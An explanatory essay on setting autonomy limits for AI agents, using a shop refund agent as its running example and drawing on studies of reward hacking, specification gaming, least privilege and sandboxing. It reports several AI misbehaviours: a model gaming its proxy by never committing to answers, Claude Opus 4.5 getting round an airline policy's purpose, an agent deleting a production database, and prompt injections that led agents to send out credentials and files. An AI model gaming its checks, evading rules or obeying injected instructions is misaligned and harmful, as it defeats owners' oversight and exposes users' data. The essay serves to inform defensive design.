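Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents, using millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software that connects to Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

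Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues against legally requiring approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

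The study gives some support to the idea that autonomy is a choice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the only cause. Anthropic infers that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

The study did not measure how often auto-approved actions caused harm, so we can't tell from it whether the extra trust is warranted. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some users may have changed that setting just because they found it annoying. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and users often interrupted for mundane reasons. In 32% of cases the user was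 supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, offers indirect evidence that people who get more work out of each instruction know what they are doing. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, against five for a novice. Sessions reached verified success, such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time for users with at least intermediate expertise, compared with 15% for novices. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and Anthropic could not see how the work turned out afterwards.

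The shop would be wrong to copy these users. As Anthropic acknowledges, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Interrupting the agent also works only if the harmful step is slow enough to stop, but a refund goes through in a single tool call.

The shop's actions are also harder to undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from other companies' software, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, but almost half involved software engineering. Its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. If the refund agent makes five calls per request and one of them sends an email, 20% of its calls are irreversible before counting any refunds.

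### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think developers should not build agents at the top of the scale. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Feng, McDonald and Zhang instead define level 5 by what the user can do.

Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed agent products and research and asked how more autonomy would affect values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concede that it can make agents more helpful and efficient, but argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that safety risks are the most worrying because they include loss of life. As long as developers decide which code an agent can use, they can block routes to harm, for example by preventing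 contact with third parties. An agent that can write and run any code could create breaches its developers didn't foresee, and perhaps override human control.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The case is a good argument for human checks where a mistake could start a war, but a much weaker one for human checks on refunds.

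The paper leaves unclear whether a coding agent in a sandbox counts as fully autonomous. Its table of levels describes full autonomy as writing and running new code, which coding agents do all day. The definition in the text, however, excludes agents that stay within predefined constraints, as sandboxed agents do. On this narrower reading, the paper argues for enforced limits and leaves room for a good deal of independent work within them. Its evidence is a reasoned survey of risks, with no measurements of how harm changes as autonomy rises.

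One objection is that limiting agents has drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues discuss one version, that fully autonomous general AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system even if someone builds it.

In the shop example, the cost of not deploying is a good reason to use the agent, but not to make it fully autonomous. If staff needed ten minutes for each of 1,000 requests, handling them by hand would cost $5,000 a week. If the agent handles them and staff review only the large refunds, review costs $50 and errors cost about $680, assuming the reviewer catches half the mistakes on large refunds. Even after paying for the agent, the shop may save thousands, and customers get their money sooner. Removing the last review would save another $50 but let through $300 more in errors.

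The balance could be different where people greatly slow the work or add their own mistakes, as in the exceptions that Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow. Mitchell and colleagues' position is most convincing where a failure would be catastrophic and a human check takes little effort. It doesn't help much in choosing among the levels below full autonomy, which is the choice most owners face.

### What the law and official guidance ask

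*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for remote biometric identification. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
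- disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For certain biometric identifications, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. But a high-risk agent at level 5 would be hard to reconcile with it, because the observer can switch the agent off but can't override a particular decision.

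These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The wording of Article 14 is unchanged. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop could probably choose whether to follow Article 14's principles.

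The six agencies' guidance is advice, not law, but it covers ordinary agents and is more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say a person should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. They recommend checkpoints for actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also say that an agent that is unsure should stop and refer the matter to a person, and that the organisation should decide in advance who is responsible for the agent's errors. They suggest asking whether the task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a process may be safer.

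Telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks is in some tension with giving rules for high-impact actions, but the two are compatible if a task can be low-risk overall and still include a few actions that aren't. Handling refunds is one such task, since refunding a sofa puts more money at risk than refunding a lamp. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and told organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy or access.

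## Writing rules that cannot be met in letter and defeated in purpose

Once the shop has decided which refunds the agent may issue alone, it has to write those limits down. Its first drafts will probably set a goal ("keep customers satisfied") or forbid an act ("no refund above $200"). An agent could follow either rule and still cost the shop a lot of money.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

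The shop can't observe satisfaction directly, so it has to use something it can count, such as the star rating a customer leaves after a claim. At first the ratings may be a fair guide. But if the agent works to raise them, it may find that overpaying customers raises them fastest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

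Researchers call the measure a proxy for the true goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the proxy becomes a less reliable measure of that goal during training. Early on, outputs that score well on the proxy tend to be good. Further training pushes the model towards unusual outputs, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, who split Goodhart's law into four variants. In the regressional variant, a high score is partly luck. If the shop tries 50 email templates and keeps the one with the best ratings, some of that template's lead was chance. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Customers like quick replies, but an agent that replies in two seconds may not have looked at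 the photo. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure without affecting the goal, for example by begging for five stars. In the adversarial variant, another party has its own aims, such as a customer who learns that threatening a bad review brings a refund.

Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when the target is a reward, the numerical score that a model learns to maximise in training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. It also mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

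*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a newer case, a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy for good answers. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to conclusions. Its proxy score rose on 84 held-out test items, but its correctness did not. The paper also proves that if a score rewards surface features and doesn't penalise abstaining, never committing is the best strategy. The model had learned its task well, but the task didn't penalise failing to answer. A refund agent judged on how few of its decisions customers dispute could do something similar by repeatedly asking for another photo and never making a decision.

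The gap between proxy and goal tends to widen as the optimiser works harder. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, the gap depends on the proxy rather than on what the optimiser intends. But a flawed proxy does not always lead to bad results. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

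### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know whether any imperfect proxy could be completely safe. They compare policies, which in this field means complete descriptions of how an agent behaves in every situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total score of policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its score under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

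J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and the true one are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. If no switch can do this, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The proxy becomes hackable if the owner rewards only the attic, because cleaning the attic alone then scores one point and cleaning the other two rooms scores zero, although the owner would get twice the value from those two.

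The safe version depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If the robot can clean a room on only some days, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable too. A policy of cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, averages 0.6 points on both the proxy and the owner's score. A policy of cleaning the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 for the owner. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score while leaving the owner worse off.

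Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. The proof covers environments with a finite number of situations and actions.

The reason is geometric. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, so we can picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as an evenly tilted slope. Suppose one slope rises to the north and the other to the north-east. Someone who walks slightly north of west climbs the first slope and descends the second. Such a direction always exists unless the slopes rise the same way or one of them is level. An agent that can adjust its probabilities by tiny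 amounts can take a small step in any direction, including that one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar picture to derive a more general form of the theorem.

Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because there is still room for a small step in the bad direction. A finite list of policies can help, because it may contain no policy in that direction. Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial safe proxy always exists for a finite list, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from their original statement.

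The theorem shows only that a bad trade exists, and an agent may never find it. It also counts some harmless disagreements. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would score badly on dishes and very well on human values, but it is very unlikely to do so by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the definition as too restrictive and calls for one that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and sets a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

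The shop isn't training its agent on a reward function, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a written refund rule. But the theorem is a good reason to doubt that a better satisfaction score will solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in practice developers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A refund cap limits the available policies. The agent could still game the ratings within the cap, but the cap would limit how much money it could lose.

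### Forbidding one route at a time

Keeping the goal and forbidding bad ways of reaching it as they come up is another approach, but it tends to fail. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that if an optimiser's highest-ranked plan is forbidden, its next choice is likely to be the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI built to produce human happiness. It does useful chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every listed drug, it starts planning to invent one that isn't on the list. Each ban rules out a particular drug but leaves the AI's reason for wanting a similar one. After each repair, the AI seems to behave well until it becomes capable enough to find the next option.

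He gives three conditions for the pattern. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal. The world must be too complicated for anyone to list all the similar options, unlike noughts and crosses, where a designer can check every square. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value.

A reply published with the article argues that the problem is real but that sensible developers wouldn't build an AI that maximises one thing subject to a list of exceptions. That is fair, and today's agents don't simply maximise a written goal. But they do search for ways to complete a task, and this can be enough to make them follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

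Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, describes a test set at a simulated airline. The airline's policy banned changes to its cheapest tickets, and the agent was supposed to refuse such requests. Instead, the model found two ways to give customers new flights using only steps that the policy allowed. It seems to have acted out of sympathy, since its reasoning included the remark "This is heartbreaking" about a customer whose relative had died. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic told the model that the policy ruled out every path to a change. Anthropic advises businesses that want to prevent an outcome to write policies against the outcome itself.

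Whether the model defeated the policy's purpose is debatable. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls one of the two solutions "legitimate" and praises it as creative problem solving, but concedes that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking. The customer would have paid more under that solution, which might have pleased an airline that mainly wanted revenue but would not have pleased one that wanted to keep its cheapest tickets fixed. It wasn't clear from the written policy which of these the airline wanted.

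Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts, nearly all of which are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write it all down. They work anyway because law, custom and shared expectations fill the gaps. A clerk told to "deal with refunds" understands without a written clause that this doesn't include paying her cousin. Agents have learned some of this from human writing, but they don't apply it reliably, and the shop can't sue an agent for breaking an implied term.

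That is another reason to prefer an allowlist to a list of forbidden acts. Yudkowsky also favours letting an AI work only within approved kinds of plan. For refunds, the shop might allow the agent to read the disputed order, refund it, send a standard email or pass the case to staff. If someone later connects a gift-card tool, the agent can't use it until the shop adds it to the list.

An allowlist can block legitimate new requests, and it fails if its entries are too broad. "May send emails", for example, allows emails with any content. An allowlist also doesn't prevent bad combinations of permitted acts. In the airline test, every step was permitted, so an allowlist of steps would have allowed the whole sequence.

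### Penalties and constraints

An owner can discourage bad results by charging for them or by ruling them out. Let R be the agent's reward and C the cost its behaviour imposes. With a penalty, the agent's task is to

maximise R − λC,

where λ (lambda) is the price of each unit of cost. With a constraint, it is to

maximise R subject to C ≤ d,

where d is the most cost the owner will accept.

Suppose the shop gives its agent 10 points for settling a complaint and 18 if the customer also leaves a very positive review. The agent can secure the review by knowingly paying $100 more than the shop owes. If the penalty is 0.05 points for each dollar overpaid, the agent scores 18 − 5 = 13 points by overpaying and 10 by paying the right amount, so it does best by overpaying and accepting the penalty.

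Doubling the penalty to 0.1 points per dollar reduces the score for overpaying to 8, so the agent pays the right amount. But if a popular blogger's review is worth 25 points, overpaying scores 15 and is again the better choice. The constraint C ≤ 0 rules out the overpayment however much a review is worth.

A huge penalty creates a different problem by making the agent refuse claims that are probably genuine. Suppose the penalty is one point per dollar wrongly paid, and a $100 claim is 80% likely to be genuine. Paying it earns 10 points but carries an average penalty of 20, so the agent refuses. A constraint that allowed no mistaken payments at all would be just as bad, because the agent can never be certain that a claim is genuine. Constraints work best on quantities that somebody can measure exactly, such as the total refunded on an order.

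Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements in training. One reason is that the penalty weight λ has no obvious meaning. A developer who lowers it appears to be adjusting a technical setting, whereas raising the limit d openly relaxes the rule. Another reason is that in some problems no value of λ gives the right answer. In one simple example of theirs, any value below 1 leads the optimiser to ignore the limit, and any value above 1 keeps it further inside the limit than necessary.

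They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried landed on the target, and the closest one that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. A method that raises the penalty when the model is below the minimum and lowers it when the model is above it reached the target at 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

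They still recommend penalties for preferences, such as short emails from the agent. They also warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but break it on new cases. A constraint used in training is therefore not an enforced limit.

The owner also has to decide whether d applies to each action or to an average. A $5 limit on the average overpayment across 1,000 refunds would let the agent overpay one customer by $5,000.

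### Repairing the refund rule

The goal "Keep customers satisfied" sets no limits, so the agent can meet it by paying every claim in full and adding compensation for the inconvenience.

A program can check the shop's second draft, "no refund above $200", but the rule applies to each refund separately. The agent could refund a $150 lamp twice and give back $300. The rule also blocks the $600 refund for a broken sofa, and an agent trying to help that customer might send three payments of $200. A rule that stops legitimate work can therefore encourage the agent to look for a way round it.

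The third draft is "total refunds on an order may not exceed the price paid". Before each payment, the program checks that

refunds already issued + proposed refund ≤ price paid.

The first lamp refund passes, since 0 + 150 is no more than 150. The second fails because it would bring the total to $300. The sofa refund passes, because the limit now depends on the order.

The shop should make the same change to its approval rule. It wanted staff to approve refunds above $100, but the agent could refund a $270 chair in three payments of $90 without asking anyone. If the threshold applies to the running total for the order, the second payment goes to staff.

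The third draft still depends on what counts as a refund and who records the price. Store credit, discount codes and free replacements also cost the shop money. If the agent can edit the order, it can change the price. If two refunds are in progress at once, each might pass because the other isn't in the records yet. A fuller version might read:

*The agent may give money or anything of value to a customer only through the refund tool, and only to the original payment method. The total for an order, including refunds in progress, may not exceed the amount recorded by the payment company. All other requests go to staff.*

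This blocks some fair claims. A customer who paid $50 to send the sofa back may deserve $650, and one whose floor the sofa scratched may deserve more. Sending these cases to staff takes a few minutes each, but is probably better than giving the agent a vague exception for "reasonable expenses".

Like any limit on amounts, the rule also can't establish whether a complaint is true. The shop could require a photo of the damage, and a program can check that the customer uploaded one, but the photo could show someone else's lamp. An uploaded photo is only a proxy for the lamp having arrived broken, and customers who learn this can exploit it, so somebody has to judge the evidence.

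### Matching the rule to the means of enforcement

Whether a program can enforce a rule depends on how precisely someone can state it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) places rules on a scale from strict to fuzzy and enforcement on a scale from hard to soft. Hard enforcement uses fixed checks, and soft enforcement relies on a model. A list of banned words suits a hard check, while "prevent hateful speech" needs a model trained to recognise such speech. Using both kinds of enforcement can catch more than either alone.

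Baracaldo warns most against relying on a prompt to enforce a precise rule, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access controls could have enforced that rule. She accepts describing rules in a prompt to guide the agent, as long as nobody mistakes the description for enforcement. Her paper is a framework illustrated with examples, so it doesn't measure how common this mistake is.

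*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines the policies for three simulated agents that handle customer service, a car's voice controls and medical records. The researchers judged that fixed code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a value or showing a standard message. The share that code could enforce ranged from 60% for medical records to 94% for the car. A language model wrote the medical policy, so the 60% figure may not reflect what a hospital would want.

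The requirements that fixed code couldn't enforce fell into four groups: how the agent should speak, not making things up, following a procedure in order, and applying common sense. Sometimes an owner can make such a rule enforceable by rewriting it. One policy barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked. The researchers suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

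Precise rules are also easier to write for an agent with a narrow job. The same study reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks. Of the 25 for specialised agents, five had checkable rules that applied across tasks, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. The shop would find such rules much harder to write if its refund agent were also its general office assistant.

Its own rules might sort like this:

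| Rule | How precise is it? | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunds on an order may not exceed the price paid | Exact | A program checks every refund |
| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | Partly exact | A program checks for a photo and a delivery record, and a judge decides what they show |
| Never promise money by email | Fuzzy for free text, exact for standard emails | The agent sends only standard emails, and staff approve the rest |
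| Be polite | Fuzzy | Instructions and training, with occasional checks by staff |

The second rule is easier to enforce if the shop splits it between the program and the judge. The program can reject claims with no evidence, which leaves the judge with fewer cases and a narrower question.

Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo describes an agent that is forbidden to send emails but must message an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. She considers resolving such conflicts an open problem for agents with many kinds of rules. With only a handful of rules, the shop can decide in advance which one takes priority.

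### Testing a draft rule

Suppose the shop worries about repeated false claims and drafts the rule "no more than three refunds per customer per month". Before adopting it, the shop should check whether the wording limits the intended effect, which is money lost to people who make false claims. "Customer" here means an account, so anyone can get round the limit by opening a second one. Counting refunds by payment card would be closer to the purpose, though some people have several cards.

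Next, the shop should check whether the agent can influence what the rule measures. If the agent labels each payment as a "refund" or a "goodwill gesture", and only refunds count, the agent partly controls its own limit. The count should come from the payment company's records, which include every payment whatever its label.

The rule also has to cover the size and timing of refunds. Three refunds could be $40 each or $600 each, so limiting the number alone doesn't limit the loss. A limit per calendar month also allows three refunds on 31 March and three more on 1 April. A limit on the total paid to one card in any 30 days would address both problems.

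Finally, the shop should look for legitimate customers the rule would block. Someone who bought six chairs in six separate orders, all broken in the same van accident, has six fair claims. The shop can search last year's refunds to count the similar cases the rule would have stopped. Staff can handle a few, but if there are dozens each week, the limit is too low, and staff who spend all day approving exceptions will soon stop reading them.

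## Limiting what the agent can reach

A refund rule covers only payments made through the refund tool. If the agent also has the password to the shop's bank account, it can pay a customer without using the tool. The shop could write another rule against that, or it could simply withhold the password, so that even an overeager, confused or hijacked agent can't misuse it.

### Why a missing credential is stronger than a rule

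In February 2026, as part of a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a deceptive email asking them to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but it included an instruction to send the colleague's credentials (the keys that give access to other systems) to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

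Anthropic's safeguards in and around the model check for actions that the user didn't ask for. In this case the user had asked for the action, so the safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Either a barrier around the folder that held the credentials or a block on unapproved destinations would have stopped the agent, because neither depends on judging intent.

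Security engineers met a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

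The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, and it couldn't keep the two separate. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, an idea from older security research. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but they couldn't give it one for the billing file because they would never have had one.

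A refund agent with a staff login is in the same position as the compiler. If a customer writes "please check order 5120 as well", the agent can use its own authority to open the order the customer named. If the agent has a ticket only for the lamp order, it cannot open order 5120.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, which makes it "inherently confusable". He recommends that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges drop to that party's.

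Applied strictly, that principle would stop the refund agent from working, since customers can't issue their own refunds. The shop has to make an exception, which should cover only one payment on one order.

### Listing what the task needs

Least privilege starts with a list of what the task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of each call, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent. The limit on returned data is easy to forget. For example, a lookup on the lamp order could return the price and delivery status without the customer's home address.

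One way to make the list is to remove permissions and see what breaks. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to catch malicious instructions in the files that tell coding agents about a project's conventions. The system ran a task with all the permissions the file requested, then reran it with one removed at a time. If the result still passed its tests, the task didn't need that permission and the file was suspicious. The system flagged all 314 attack files and three of the 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

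The shop could do the same by replaying old claims on a copy of its systems. The result would apply only to those claims, so a permission needed once a year would probably look unnecessary.

Asking a model to write the list is less reliable. In tests on AuthBench, a benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), frontier models could withhold access a task needed while granting access it didn't. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents also often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, so the shop can't give an agent a wide set of tools and expect restraint.

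*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much access such lists can remove. The tasks came from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. This rose to 84.4% when a small classifier also read each task's description and predicted what access the task needed.

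The classifier left very little unneeded access, but it withheld at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should keep this figure below 10%, and no version he tried did. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld needed permissions in 11% of tasks but granted nearly twice as much unneeded access, weighted by risk. Either classifier can also grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the task description.

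The refund agent avoids most of this difficulty because its job is narrow. Every claim needs the same few permissions, so a person can write the list once, and only the order number changes.

### Issuing the access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent access only to the resources and operations its job requires, and only for as long as needed, with credentials that expire when the job ends. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up. In one of their scenarios, a support agent keeps relying on an old approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

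The most valuable credentials can stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code works with GitHub, a service that stores code. The agent gets a credential that works only with a relay outside its sandbox. The relay checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing the right branch of the project, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request. A hijacked agent could misuse the relay within the limits of these checks, but it couldn't steal the real credential.

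Reading, writing and deleting should be separate permissions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. An agent with read-only access can still expose private data, but it can't empty a database. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises denying agents write access to logs. In its example, someone outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

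Network access should be off until someone has a reason to turn it on. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with it off, according to *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both network limits and file limits. An agent with open network access can send out whatever it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can escape its sandbox and reach the network.

The agent must also be unable to edit its own limits. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed session that can write to Claude Code's settings files can add permissions that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Settings that come with someone else's project need the same caution. By January 2026, outsiders had reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic fixed this by not reading the project's settings until the user had decided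 whether to trust it.

### Three designs for different users

Anthropic contains Claude differently in three products. On the claude.ai chat website, code runs in a container, an isolated space on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. The agent can't reach the user's own files, which keeps it from damaging them but also from doing much work on them.

Claude Code needs a developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first, developers had to approve every change, command and network connection, and they developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files but change only those in the project folder, and has no network access by default.

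In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The tighter limit gave the agent more freedom, because nobody needs to approve each edit when the edits can't land outside the project folder. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented or how much time it saved. OpenAI follows a similar principle with Codex, which can take low-risk actions freely in a bounded environment but must stop for review before riskier ones.

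Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. Its file tools and add-ons still work directly on the machine, so Anthropic considers the sandbox inadequate for fully unattended work and recommends isolating the whole program.

Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to tell a harmless command from one that deletes their files. It uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user shares and its own settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the part that runs the model outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still help the user fix the fault. The company considers the loss of security minimal.

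| Design | What the agent can reach | What the user must understand | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Files within the session | Nothing technical | No lasting workspace, and no access to the user's own files |
| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Files on the machine, with changes limited to the project folder, and approved sites | Commands that need approval | Depends on the user's skill and attention |
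| Virtual machine (Cowork) | Shared folders, and any services the user connects | Which folders and services to share | Slower start, more to go wrong, less visible to security staff |

Anthropic advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. Too many barriers slow down an expert, while a non-expert may approve something dangerous without understanding it. The same person can be an expert on one task and a non-expert on another. A refund clerk can judge whether a photo shows a broken lamp but probably can't judge a database query, so the shop should ask clerks about photos and use fixed limits for queries.

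### What an allowlist entry permits

A company that runs someone else's program on its private data may want to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) showed why this is difficult. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson considered total isolation impractical. A useful program needs some legitimate channels, and it can misuse them to leak the data.

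One of Lampson's examples is the bill for using a program. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so the program could encode secrets in it. A restricted format might reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel for leaks in even a moderately complex system.

Cowork had a leak of this kind. It needs to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so that service was on its allowlist. An outside party showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The network filter let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist, which is how the sandbox was designed to work.

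Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as permission to use everything reachable through it. It closed this route by also checking that each request belongs to the user's own session. Claude Code has a similar weakness. Anthropic has warned that the tool's network filter checks the domain but not the traffic, so allowing a broad domain such as GitHub could let data out.

In the shop, an agent that can write freely to any address could send out the whole customer list. If it can only choose one of 16 standard emails and send it to the address on the order, each choice carries at most four bits of information (2⁴ = 16). The agent could still leak a little through the timing of emails or the size of refunds, but a customer list would take a very long time to send that way.

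### What isolation costs

Tight limits break some tasks and make others more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy limited network access to a fixed list, made most system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost.

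Seven of the tasks required something the policy forbade, so they were impossible. The researchers showed that the other 82 were still solvable, but the average success rate on them fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone accounted for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop.

Nearly all the harm was on tasks whose usual solution no longer worked. On the 32 solvable tasks of this kind, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose to about 2.6 times their former level. Success barely changed on the other 50. An owner can therefore predict much of the harm by checking beforehand whether the usual way of doing each task still works. The shop could replay last month's claims under its new limits and look for the ones that fail.

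The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. Most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer. In two tasks examined more closely, almost all the extra cost came from agents building their own substitutes for what the policy blocked. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so listing them in the instructions might have saved some of this effort, though the study didn't test that.

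Limits also need upkeep. If the shop changes its courier, the agent can't check deliveries until someone adds the new courier's site to the allowlist. Someone must also remember to remove the old site, since the agent will keep working even if they forget.

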